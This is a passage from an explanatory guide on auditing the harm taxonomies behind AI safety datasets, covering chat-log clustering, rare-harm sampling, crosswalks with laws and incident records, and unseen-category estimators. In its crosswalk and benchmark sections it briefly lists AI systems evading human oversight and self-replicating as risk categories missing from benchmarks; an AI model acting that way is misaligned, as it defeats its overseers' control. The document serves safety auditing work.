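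SHIP puts categories below the threshold into "other", which it never subdivides. It then prompts a model to suggest further categories from general knowledge and keeps those with enough conversations. The table shows the average number of categories per attribute at the middle level for WildChat.

| ε | Found in the log | Suggested by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
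| 10 | 86.3 | 30.3 |

The conversations came from the same source each time, but the number of categories found more than doubled as the privacy guarantee weakened. A short list of categories may therefore reflect the privacy setting more than the variety of the log.

The model's suggestions don't fully make up for the loss, because they come from Simula, the same generator that missed a quarter of the experts' concepts for harmful content. Conversations can confirm that a suggested category occurs, but a rare kind of conversation that the model never suggests stays in "other". Anyone who uses such a taxonomy to look for gaps should check which categories came from the data.

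Unusual combinations can go unrecorded even when each part is common. In a test with synthetic chats, one conversation moved from programming to finance, chemistry, law and history, and SHIP recorded only programming. A safety team might care about such a sequence, for example when a user asks innocent questions before a harmful one.

Companies face fewer restrictions when they study their own logs. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the check that removes clusters with private details, but lets only a small number of staff see the results. An outside auditor could ask a company to run the comparison internally and report how many clusters it withheld and what share of conversations they contained. The auditor would then at least know how much of the log the published categories leave out.

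### Rare but severe harms

A usage log can show that a kind of request exists, but the request's frequency doesn't determine how many examples a safety dataset needs. Millions of people ask for help with emails, while perhaps a handful ask for help with a biological weapon. Critics can rightly object that a dataset built to match the log would contain almost nothing about the weapon.

Random sampling also needs large samples to find rare kinds of conversation. If a harmful kind occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 50,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. The sample would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of containing at least one, and an average of 2.5 million to reach a minimum cluster size of 25. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

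Targeted sampling helps considerably. Suppose a filter keeps 1% of all conversations but 80% of the harmful kind. The harmful kind would then make up about 1 in 1,250 of the conversations kept, so a set of 50,000 would contain about 40. Producing that set means screening 5 million conversations. At Clio's 2024 cost of $48.81 per 100,000, even fully analyzing all 5 million would cost about $2,400.

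But a filter works best for harms that someone has already imagined. If it keeps only 10% of the conversations showing an unexpected kind of harm, the same 50,000 conversations would contain about 5 of them. Anthropic used a broader filter after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It selected conversations in which Claude used the new ability, whether or not they seemed harmful, and clustered those. Filtering by circumstance depends less on guessing the harm but leaves a lot of harmless material to go through.

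Some people who intend serious harm will hide their intent. They can split a request among several chatbots or give a false reason, and the log would show only innocent-looking fragments. A log also can't show what people later did with the answers.

Other harms don't appear in any single conversation. In *SAFETY NUDGES*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that checks live chats for fourteen kinds of harm, with an "other" option. They deliberately left out job losses, unequal access to AI and environmental costs, because one conversation generally can't establish them. An auditor who wants a taxonomy to include such harms needs sources other than chat logs.

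## What do laws, incident records and other taxonomies add?

Some harms leave little trace in a chat log, because they happen after the conversation ends or affect someone who never took part in it. An auditor may still find them in a law, a news report or another team's taxonomy. The auditor can then make a crosswalk, which compares each entry in that source with the categories in the audit's own taxonomy.

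### How a crosswalk works

For each entry, the auditor looks for a definition in the taxonomy that covers it and records a full match, a partial match or no match. The auditor has to compare definitions rather than names, because people who write about AI risks often use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*).

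The auditor then inspects the entries without a full match and searches the dataset for prompts of each kind. For the invented dataset's twelve categories, four entries might turn out like this:

| Entry in the outside source | Match | Prompts in the dataset | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake messages from a bank | Full (fraud) | 300 | No gap |
| Copying protected books or music | None | 200 | Gap in the scheme |
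| Exploiting a person's age to influence their decisions | Partial (fraud, harassment) | 8 | Gap in the scheme |
| Helping an AI system escape human oversight | None | 0 | Gap in both |

The gap involving a person's age is easy to miss. The fraud category covers tricking an elderly relative out of money, and the harassment category covers threatening them, but neither covers quietly pressuring them to change a will. An auditor who treats a partial match as full coverage would not look for those eight prompts.

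Partial matches can also change the reported coverage. If a source has 50 entries, of which 30 match fully, 15 match partly and 5 don't match, the auditor could report 90% coverage by counting the partial matches or 60% by excluding them. It is safer to split each partly matched entry and treat the part that no definition covers as unmatched.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures and has a similar problem. It matches them by type of risk, which counts more incidents as covered than matching by text would, because a company can disclose a risk without adequately describing what happened.

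Very broad categories make a taxonomy's coverage look better than it is. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) asked 26 workers to classify 130 risks from workplace AI agents, with "no good fit" as an option. Using a taxonomy from MIT's AI Risk Repository, the workers found a category 96.9% of the time, but 52% of their answers were the same category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". An auditor should check whether one category accounts for most of the matches.

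### Which list to start from

La Malfa and colleagues also compared their 15-category taxonomy of workplace-agent risks with ten others. Nine of the ten had a full match for discriminatory outcomes. None had a full match for operational failures or strategic failures, and most had no match at all for either.

Because this comparison starts from the new taxonomy's categories, it can reveal gaps only in the ten others. An auditor looking for gaps in their own taxonomy has to start from the entries in the others. Some of the gaps in the ten taxonomies also reflect a difference in purpose. One covers only speech generators, so there was little reason to include strategic failures.

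Auditors can sometimes start from existing matches between taxonomies. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) describes IBM software that links several published taxonomies in a standard format. Auditors would still need to add their own taxonomy and recheck any partial matches.

### Gaps in safety benchmarks

Two crosswalks deal directly with alignment data, specifically safety benchmarks. The first uses AIR 2024, a four-level taxonomy of 314 risks. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), AIR 2024's developers drew the risks from eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies. They then mapped three earlier benchmarks onto the taxonomy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that the most comprehensive benchmark covered only 71% of the third-level categories. The omissions included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups.

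*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. None of the questions addressed evasion of human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or the ability to do AI research. The mapping revealed these gaps because the Code had a category for each. Benchmarks published since 2025 may have filled some of them.

### How AIR-BENCH Live turns laws into categories

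Governments keep passing laws, so a crosswalk goes out of date. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark built on AIR 2024, automates much of the updating:

1. A program searches 16 sources of AI policy and legislation, including the US Congress, the EU AI Office and China's internet regulator. A language model extracts individual clauses and translates them into English where necessary.
2. Filters keep the clauses that mention a concrete harm, and a person reviews them.
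3. A model splits each clause into fragments, because one clause may describe several risks.
4. For each fragment, an agent works down the taxonomy from the broadest level, using a summary of each branch. When it reaches a third-level category, it either matches the fragment to one of the specific risks there or proposes a new one.
5. Another agent checks the matches and proposals against the risks in every branch.
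6. A person reviews the results, along with the agents' reasons.

The fifth step prevents duplicates. For example, a fragment about faked recordings of a candidate might look new in the politics branch even if the misinformation branch already lists a risk that covers it.

The update added 21 risks, for a total of 335. They came from 31 clauses in seven jurisdictions, counting the OECD and a set of international commitments. The United States supplied 17 of the clauses, including 10 from one document by its standards agency, NIST. China supplied 6. The new risks include theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks and violations of children's privacy.

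This is direct evidence that the taxonomy behind an alignment dataset had fallen behind the law. It is weaker evidence that the method finds most of what is missing, because the paper doesn't report how often the agents put a new kind of risk in an existing category. Language models often choose a poorly fitting label over "none", and a reviewer could easily accept the match if it looked plausible.

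### What AIR-BENCH Live can't add

Suppose a clause in a new law forbids chatbots from encouraging users to depend on them emotionally. The first filter looks for words connected with concrete harms, such as weapons, fraud or hate speech, so it could discard the clause before any agent reads it. The filter is meant to remove clauses that a benchmark can't test, such as those about committees or budgets, but an auditor using this method should read a random sample of the discarded clauses.

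If the clause did get through, the agent would have to put it under an existing third-level category. Those categories include self-injury and advice in heavily regulated industries, but none is about emotional dependence. The pipeline can add only specific risks at the fourth level, and its developers have to make any larger change by hand. The 21 new risks it found at that level therefore don't show that the upper levels are complete. The pipeline also can't add an axis, such as whether the harm falls on the user or on someone else.

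Laws are also biased towards harms that politicians have noticed and think they can regulate. Some of these harms are specific to one political system. For example, AIR-BENCH Live marks its category for disrupting social order as unique to China, and an auditor elsewhere may not consider everything in it harmful. The update searched only government sources, although the original taxonomy also drew on company policies.

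### What 9,705 news articles added

Incident databases collect reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 9,705 articles about such incidents to extend a taxonomy of mitigations, the steps people take to prevent or respond to failures. MIT researchers had built the original taxonomy by sorting 831 mitigations from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories.

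GPT-5 mini extracted mitigations from the articles and drafted categories for them in batches. The researchers compared these drafts with the MIT taxonomy by hand and grouped the ones that didn't match into nine new subcategories. The model then labeled the mitigations in 6,893 articles using all 32 subcategories, with up to five labels per article.

Of the 23,994 labels, 9,629 fell in the new subcategories and 14,365 in the old ones. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion, but the size of the change depends on the comparison:

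| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New labels relative to old labels | 9,629 ÷ 14,365 | 67% |
| New labels as a share of all labels | 9,629 ÷ 23,994 | 40% |
| New subcategories relative to old ones | 9 ÷ 23 | 39% |

None of these figures measures the share of mitigations that didn't fit the old taxonomy. The model could choose from both old and new subcategories, so some mitigations with a new label might also have fitted an old one. To measure that share, an auditor would label a random sample using only the 23 old subcategories and a "none" option.

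One new category, avoidance and denial, covers companies that reject responsibility for a harm. Frameworks that recommend good practice are unlikely to include it, just as ethics journals are unlikely to list "dominance" as a human value. However, Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that denial limits a company's liability rather than the harm. Adding the category is therefore partly a change of scope, because it changes what counts as a mitigation. The study doesn't use alignment data, but an auditor could apply the same method to reports of harmful chatbot conversations.

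### Missing axes in incident reports

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children. It also studied incidents rather than alignment data, but the harms are closer to those in a safety dataset. The researchers started from general taxonomies and found cases that the existing types of harm couldn't describe without losing something important. They added types such as sexualization (316 incidents) and compulsive use (79). Most of the additions went below the top-level categories, which largely kept their original structure.

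Two of their cases also suggest missing axes. In Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so a taxonomy that considers only harm to users would leave them out. In the United States, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues observe that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A dataset of single prompts can't test for this, however many categories it has.

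Incidents also added a category that generated examples had missed. La Malfa and colleagues built their workplace taxonomy from 222 real incidents, 11 documented agent failures and 8,356 scenarios written by a language model. One of the 15 categories, geopolitical and security risks, came only from incidents.

### Which harms reach the news

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters an incident must pass before it appears in a database: someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record the incident and report it, and the report must then be found and judged to be in scope.

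Differences at each stage compound. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages and a gradual one has a 50% chance. About 53% of the dramatic cases would reach the database (0.9⁶), compared with 1.6% of the gradual ones (0.5⁶). If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 34 times as many dramatic cases.

Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to over-represent sudden, novel harms to English-speaking people with the means to complain. Their example of a harm that may never become a news story is a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The two main databases also probably share many sources, so a harm's absence from both is little more informative than its absence from one.

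### What developers and researchers list

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) sorts three groups of risks into the same seven categories, so they can be compared directly. The first group comes from model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. The second comes from researchers' lists collected in the MIT repository, and the third comes from the AI Incident Database. The table shows five of the seven categories.

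| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The other two categories, bias or toxicity and failures of the system itself, make up about 81% of the risks that developers mention and 51% of incidents. Developers mostly describe problems they can observe while testing a model. Researchers focus more on slow, society-wide harms that rarely make the news. Both groups mention malicious use less often than it appears in incidents, perhaps because it depends on what other people decide to do.

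These percentages measure emphasis rather than completeness. A risk that only one researcher has mentioned may be the one an auditor needs. Because all three sources were sorted into the same seven categories, the comparison also couldn't reveal an eighth category.

Rao and colleagues also tried a taxonomy from Google DeepMind and found that it had no category for failures of the system itself, such as a model that can't handle long texts. Risks that didn't clearly fit anywhere ended up under "representation and toxicity", which grew to over 62% of the catalog. The closest category in the MIT taxonomy held 44%. The catalog contains risk descriptions, not training or test prompts, but an auditor could similarly label a dataset with two taxonomies and compare the category sizes. A category that is much larger under one taxonomy may contain items that belong somewhere else.

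### When taxonomies copy one another

Comparing a taxonomy with others is more likely to reveal gaps if they were developed independently. In 2024, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework in its review missed about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. If five taxonomies each missed 30% of risks independently, only about 0.2% of risks would be missing from all five (0.3⁵), but if four of them had copied the first, the figure would still be 30%.

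Real taxonomies are somewhere in between. The MIT repository adapted its categories from DeepMind's and added the one for system failures. A team that copied DeepMind's list unchanged would have missed that category. Jiao and colleagues also took some of their categories from DeepMind's work, and Aegis 2.0 took its core categories from those that existing safety taxonomies shared.

A growing number of sources can therefore be misleading. The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) listed 43 frameworks and 23 subdomains of risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now lists 74 frameworks and 24 subdomains. The original 23 subdomains may have covered nearly everything, but the newer frameworks may also have borrowed from the older ones, or the subdomains may be broad enough to absorb risks that should have their own.

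An auditor should find out where each taxonomy got its categories and treat closely related taxonomies as a single source. For the invented dataset, a consumer agency's record of complaints would probably add more than another taxonomy based on DeepMind's. People who lost their pensions after reckless advice may have complained to the agency, even if no paper on AI risk mentions them.

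## How many categories are still undiscovered?

An auditor who has found several missing categories will want to know how many more there are. Ecologists face the same problem when they trap animals in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. The species they caught only once or twice help them estimate this. Those species could easily have been missed, so if there are many of them, the ecologists probably missed others. Common species are of little help because they would turn up in almost any sample.

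In an audit, each unmapped prompt corresponds to a trapped animal, and each theme (a group of prompts that might become a category) to a species. Suppose reviewers read all 400 prompts in the invented dataset's "other" bin and confirm that 214 are unmapped. These fall into three broad kinds: copyright, reckless financial advice, and pressure on a relative to change a will. The reviewers then sort them more finely, for example by separating copying a novel from copying song lyrics, and end up with 25 themes.

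| Prompts in the theme | Number of themes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3, 4, 8, 15, 29, 61 and 70 | 1 of each size |

Let n be the number of prompts (214), k the number of themes found so far (25), and fᵢ the number of themes with exactly i prompts. Here f₁ is 12 and f₂ is 6. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes three questions that people sometimes confuse.

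| Question | Method | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the next unmapped prompt to have a new theme? | Good–Turing | 5.6% |
| How many themes exist in total? | Chao1 | At least 37 |
| How many new themes would another 214 unmapped prompts contain? | Good–Toulmin | About 7 |

### The chance that the next prompt is new

The missing mass is the share of all possible unmapped prompts whose themes the reviewers haven't yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, is simply

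missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n = 12 ÷ 214 ≈ 5.6%

Of the 214 unmapped prompts, 12 have a theme that appears in none of the others, so each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had read the other 213. The reviewers can therefore expect about one new theme in the next 18 unmapped prompts. Only 214 of the 400 prompts were unmapped, so if later bins are like this one, reaching 18 unmapped prompts means reading about 33 in total.

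Ecologists call the remaining 94.4% the sample coverage. This is a share of prompts, whereas an audit's coverage is a share of categories.

### At least 37 themes

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the rare themes to estimate the total:

total themes ≥ k + f₁² ÷ (2f₂) = 25 + 144 ÷ 12 = 37

Suppose every rare theme would appear λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of themes that appear zero, one and two times should then be in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. The reviewers found 12 themes that appear once and 6 that appear twice, so λ is 1 and the number of unseen themes is 12.

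Chao1 estimates the minimum number of unseen themes. The true number is higher if some rare themes are much rarer than others, and the estimate can be far too low. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model to a question about oil producers. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once and two twice. The example assumes that 21 more meanings existed, each with a 1% chance of appearing in any given answer. Good–Turing estimated the missing mass at 20%, close to the true 21%, but Chao1 estimated only 2.25 unseen meanings.

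Chao1 also fails when no theme has exactly two prompts, because it divides by f₂, which is then zero. A common variant avoids this by replacing the second term with f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1)), which gives a total of about 34 in the example.

### When a rare theme is a paraphrase

Suppose a second reviewer finds that six of the 12 single-prompt themes are really paraphrases of larger ones. "Type out the words of this ballad", for example, belongs with song lyrics. That leaves 19 themes, with six seen once and six seen twice:

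19 + 36 ÷ 12 = 22

Relabeling six prompts cut the estimated total from 37 themes to 22, fewer than the 25 the reviewers thought they had already found. It also halved the missing mass, to 2.8%.

Biologists have the same difficulty with DNA, because a reading error can make a familiar microbe look like a new one. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, examined 9,988 DNA sequences from viruses in pig feces. These seemed to come from 8,833 types, of which 8,025 appeared only once, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was 62,057. Chiu and Chao then estimated, using only the types seen two, three and four times, that 2,831 types should have appeared once, which reduced the estimated total to 10,261.

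Their correction needs far more data than most audits have. In the invented dataset, f₃ and f₄ are both 1, and the formula estimates 45 single-prompt themes, though the reviewers saw only 12. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* (2025), a study of insect diversity, had to adapt the correction because it could produce negative numbers when data was sparse. With only 12 themes to check, a reviewer can instead compare each one with all the others.

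Deleting rare themes removes the evidence that others are missing. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* (2025), one popular program for cleaning DNA data removes sequences that appear only once, while another keeps them. The choice of program can therefore change the Chao1 estimate. InsTag's filter drops tags that appear fewer than 20 times, which would leave no tags that appear only once (f₁ = 0), so Chao1 would estimate the number of missing tags as zero.

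### Predicting what more prompts would reveal

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, describe the answer that Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later developed. It alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

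118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

If the new sample is t times the size of the old one, the general formula is

new themes ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

For another 214 unmapped prompts, t is 1 and the formula predicts 7 new themes. Eriksson's error formula gives a 95% range of 0 to about 18, but this range is only approximate because his formula is meant for large samples.

The formula becomes unstable when t is greater than 1, because powers of t then grow rapidly with theme size instead of shrinking. The largest themes dominate the result, even though they provide almost no information about unseen ones. For another 428 prompts, t is 2, and the theme with 70 prompts contributes −2⁷⁰, so the formula predicts about −1.2 × 10²¹ new themes.

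Stopping the sum after a fixed number of terms can still give a badly biased answer. Orlitsky and colleagues noticed that the estimate tends to switch between too high and too low as the stopping point moves, so they average over many random stopping points to cancel much of the bias. This smoothed version predicts about 8 new themes from another 428 prompts, although rounding one of its settings down instead of up gives 10.

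Orlitsky and colleagues proved that no method, including smoothing, can predict accurately for every possible population once t grows faster than the logarithm of n. By their error bound, doubling t without losing accuracy requires squaring the sample size. An auditor satisfied with the accuracy that 214 unmapped prompts give at t = 2 would need about 46,000 for the same guarantee at t = 4.

Eriksson tested the smoothed version on eight populations, including the words of *Hamlet* and American surnames. He calculated ranges that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time. Depending on the population, they contained it 48% to 93% of the time at t = 2 and 0% to 90% of the time at t = 5. His own method came close to 95% in nearly every case, so an auditor who needs to predict beyond a doubling should probably use that instead.

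### Counting the theorems a model knows

Researchers have used the smoothed formula to study language models, though not to audit datasets. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used it to estimate how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model could name. They asked each of nine models for 20 theorems, 30,000 times. They discarded any answer they couldn't find in a reference source and treated two names as the same theorem if both led to the same page. They then counted how often each theorem appeared and used the counts to estimate how many more the model could name.

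Adding an estimate of the theorems each model hadn't named changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20% to 50% of their knowledge. That range doesn't fit the theorem results very well, since seven of the nine models had named more than half of their estimated total.

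The team tested the method by using a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest contained, and the predictions closely matched the true numbers. These tests cover t up to 3, but the published totals use t = 100. At t = 100, the worst-case guarantee from Orlitsky and colleagues is useless even with 600,000 answers.

Li and colleagues chose 100 because their estimates leveled off at about t = 80. However, the formula's estimates level off whatever the data, so a plateau is no evidence that the model has few theorems left to name. With a limit of eight terms, which worked best for most models, the weights approach fixed values as t grows: 8 for theorems seen once, −28 for those seen twice, 56 for those seen three times, and so on.

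Some of the totals also contradict each other. The researchers estimated that Qwen2.5-7B had 95 diseases of particular body parts left to name, but zero diseases left to name overall. For Mistral 7B, the estimates were 1,234 and 417. Diseases of particular body parts are a subset of all diseases, so at least one estimate in each pair is wrong.

An auditor could adapt the method by repeatedly asking a model to name harms that the taxonomy lacks. The total would then include only harms that the model could name in response to that request.

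### Counting the meanings of an answer

If a model gives many different answers to the same question, it is probably unsure. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, asked models each question ten times and grouped answers with the same meaning. Ten answers may not include every meaning the model could produce, so they also estimated the total number, which they call the semantic alphabet size. One of their estimates comes from Good–Turing:

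total meanings ≈ kn ÷ (n − f₁)

For the 25 themes, this gives 25 × 214 ÷ 202, or about 26.5, compared with 37 from Chao1. The formula assumes that if 5.6% of prompts have unseen themes, 5.6% of themes are unseen. But unseen themes are usually rare, so a small share of prompts can contain a large share of the themes.

The formula also fails when all ten answers differ, because n − f₁ is then zero. McCabe and colleagues also calculated a second measure, based on how similar the answers are, and used the larger of the two when both were available.

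They tested the combined estimate on five models and four sets of questions, and first used it to correct the entropy of the answers' meanings. Ten answers usually give too low a figure, so they compared each corrected figure with one from 100 answers. The correction reduced the error for every combination of model and question set. For Gemma 3 on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

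The number of meanings was also a good indicator of wrong answers, and tied for first with two other methods after allowing for statistical uncertainty. One of those two was the similarity measure on its own, so it isn't clear that estimating unseen meanings helped with this task. McCabe and colleagues didn't check the estimated numbers of meanings directly, because nobody knows the true ones. They also took the grouping of answers as given, which an auditor can't safely do with themes.

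### Duplicates, templates and tags

All these formulas treat the prompts as independent random draws, but prompts in alignment datasets often aren't. A paid worker may submit several versions of one idea, or a developer may fill a template with different names.

Suppose that in three of the six themes with two prompts, the same person wrote both. If the auditor counts writers instead of prompts, and the larger themes each have at least three writers, f₁ rises from 12 to 15 and f₂ falls from 6 to 3. Chao1 then gives 25 + 225 ÷ 6, or about 63 themes instead of 37, so the repeated prompts had made the search look more complete than it was.

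*The Rest is Silence* (Moss, Hajič and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much Gregorian chant scholars have yet to catalog. It counts each chant only once per manuscript, because using a chant twice in one church doesn't make other churches more likely to use it. An auditor can similarly count each theme once per writer, template or batch. Eriksson also notes that butterfly observations are more likely to be independent from day to day than from one specimen to the next. He adds that nobody yet has a satisfactory way to measure the uncertainty when the specimens in a batch depend on one another.

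Open-ended tags from a language model are a particularly difficult case. The model writes several tags in one reply and may avoid repeating itself, so the tags aren't independent. Another model might use a different set of tags altogether.

Chao1 estimates can vary widely with the sample and the model that produced it. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model suggest short instructions that might improve answers on a benchmark, in three runs of 60 suggestions. They then used Chao1 to estimate how many different instructions existed. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the estimate was 337, but leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. In another comparison, switching to a more capable model raised the estimate from 337 to 1,061.

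### The level of detail decides the answer

The same 214 prompts can support very different estimates, depending on how finely the reviewers sort them.

| How reviewers sort the prompts | Themes found | Missing mass | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad kinds | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| Finer themes | 25 | 5.6% | 37 |
| Every prompt separately | 214 | 100% | 23,005 |

The last total uses the variant for cases where f₂ is zero. Which row to use depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants new categories as broad as "fraud" should sort the prompts at that level, where there is no sign of a fourth kind in this sample. Someone planning subcategories may need the finer themes.

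Spangher and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. When they merged only suggestions that shared at least half their words, almost every suggestion counted as new, and the number of new suggestions seemed unlimited. When they lowered the threshold to a quarter of the words, the estimates for five benchmarks ranged from about 191 to 550.

Mixing broad and narrow themes is worse than consistently using themes that are too broad or too narrow. Reviewers may put every request for lyrics in one theme because there are so many, then give each unusual prompt its own narrow theme. This creates extra single-prompt themes and raises the estimate, even if the unusual prompts have a lot in common. To avoid this, reviewers can write down how broad a theme should be, with a few examples, before they start.

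### What the sample can't reach

The estimate of 37 covers only the kinds of prompt that annotators tend to put in "other". To include the roughly 500 unmapped prompts with named labels, the auditor would need a random sample of the whole dataset.

Moss and colleagues give an example from a database of written music. The ten largest institutions hold works by 20,778 composers, and the Chao1 estimate of the total, based on those holdings, is 32,989. But the full database of 2,933 institutions already contains 48,524 composers. Small collections hold composers whom the large libraries lack, and no calculation from the large libraries' holdings would have revealed them.

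Even a random sample of the whole dataset has this problem. If nobody who wrote prompts for the dataset asked a chatbot to confirm that strangers were following them, that kind of request adds nothing to f₁ or f₂, and the estimate is the same whether such requests are common elsewhere or don't exist. The problem is worst for generated data, where Chao1 at best estimates how many kinds of request the generator would eventually write.

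None of the formulas can detect a missing axis either, because they count themes only along the axis that the reviewers used for sorting.

### When to stop reading

Many reviewers stop when new items no longer produce new themes. Suppose they stop after 20 unmapped prompts in a row with nothing new. If the missing mass is still 5.6%, there is a 32% chance that the next 20 prompts will show nothing new. The chance of stopping too soon is higher if the reviewers keep reading until such a run appears, because they have many opportunities to get one by luck.

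A fixed test is easier to interpret. If the reviewers choose 20 unmapped prompts at random and find no new themes, a missing mass of up to 14% is still plausible at the 95% confidence level. With 100 prompts, the limit falls to about 3%. Order also matters, because 20 consecutive prompts from one template will probably share a theme. Shuffling the prompts first breaks up these runs, but it doesn't make the duplicates independent.

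Alternatively, the reviewers can track f₁ ÷ n as they read and stop when it falls below a level they chose in advance, such as 1%. This uses everything they have read instead of only the latest prompts. But reviewers who sort prompts into broad themes will tend to stop earlier, because they stop finding new themes sooner than reviewers who use narrow ones.

A missing mass of 1% could be one undiscovered theme that accounts for one unmapped prompt in 100, or 100 undiscovered themes that each account for one in 10,000. Reviewers looking for rare but severe harms may therefore need to continue long after the stopping rule is met, or search for those harms directly.

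## How can an auditor tell whether a proposed category is worth adding?

Suppose the search for gaps in the invented dataset has produced four candidate categories: copyright, reckless financial advice, pressure on a relative to change a will, and "urgent requests", in which users say they have no time to explain. All four sound plausible. The auditor can put each one through five tests:

1. Can people who had no part in the discovery apply the definition?
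2. Do they agree with one another more often than chance would produce?
3. Do the candidate's prompts fall outside the existing categories?
4. Do similar prompts turn up in fresh data?
5. Does the category make a difference to training or evaluation?

### A definition that newcomers can apply

A usable definition specifies what belongs in the category, what doesn't, and where near misses go. A definition of reckless financial advice might read: "The user wants encouragement or instructions for a decision that puts their own money at serious risk. If the user wants to take other people's money by deception, choose fraud. If the user only wants to know how an investment works, choose harmless."

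The auditor gives this text to annotators who haven't discussed the candidate, along with prompts that weren't used in writing it. The original prompts would make the test too easy, because the auditor adjusted the wording to fit them. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of instructions to coding agents, avoids this problem by leaving out the 166 instructions that the researchers read while refining their codebook. They calculated agreement on the other 512.

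### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who rarely use a category will agree on most prompts simply because both keep answering no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

As before, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Suppose two newcomers decide whether each of 200 prompts is reckless financial advice.

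| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 10 | 10 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 170 |

The two annotators agree on 180 of the 200 prompts, or 90%. Each says yes to 10% of prompts, so by chance they would both say yes to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is low because they both said yes to only 10 of the 30 prompts that at least one of them chose.

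Kappa also depends on the mix of prompts. If each annotator had said yes to half the sample, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. An auditor should therefore include plenty of likely members and near misses, and publish the full table of counts.

An average agreement score for the whole taxonomy can hide a category that annotators apply inconsistently. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), three annotators applied one codebook for supportive messages, and kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.94 across categories. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 on 18 software defects, with a plausible range from 0.56 to 1.

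The auditor should calculate kappa before the annotators discuss their disagreements. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of errors that AI makes when repairing programs, initial agreement was 0.82 for one set of labels and 0.49 for another. The annotators then talked until they agreed on every label, so a later calculation would have shown perfect agreement for both.

### Can a language model be the newcomer?

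*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that capable models following a detailed codebook can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though weaker models don't do so consistently. But models may also agree with each other for reasons that people don't share, so at least one annotator should be a person. In *Between the Commits*, two models reached a kappa of 0.81 with each other, while a human researcher who labeled 55 of the instructions reached only about 0.71 with either model.

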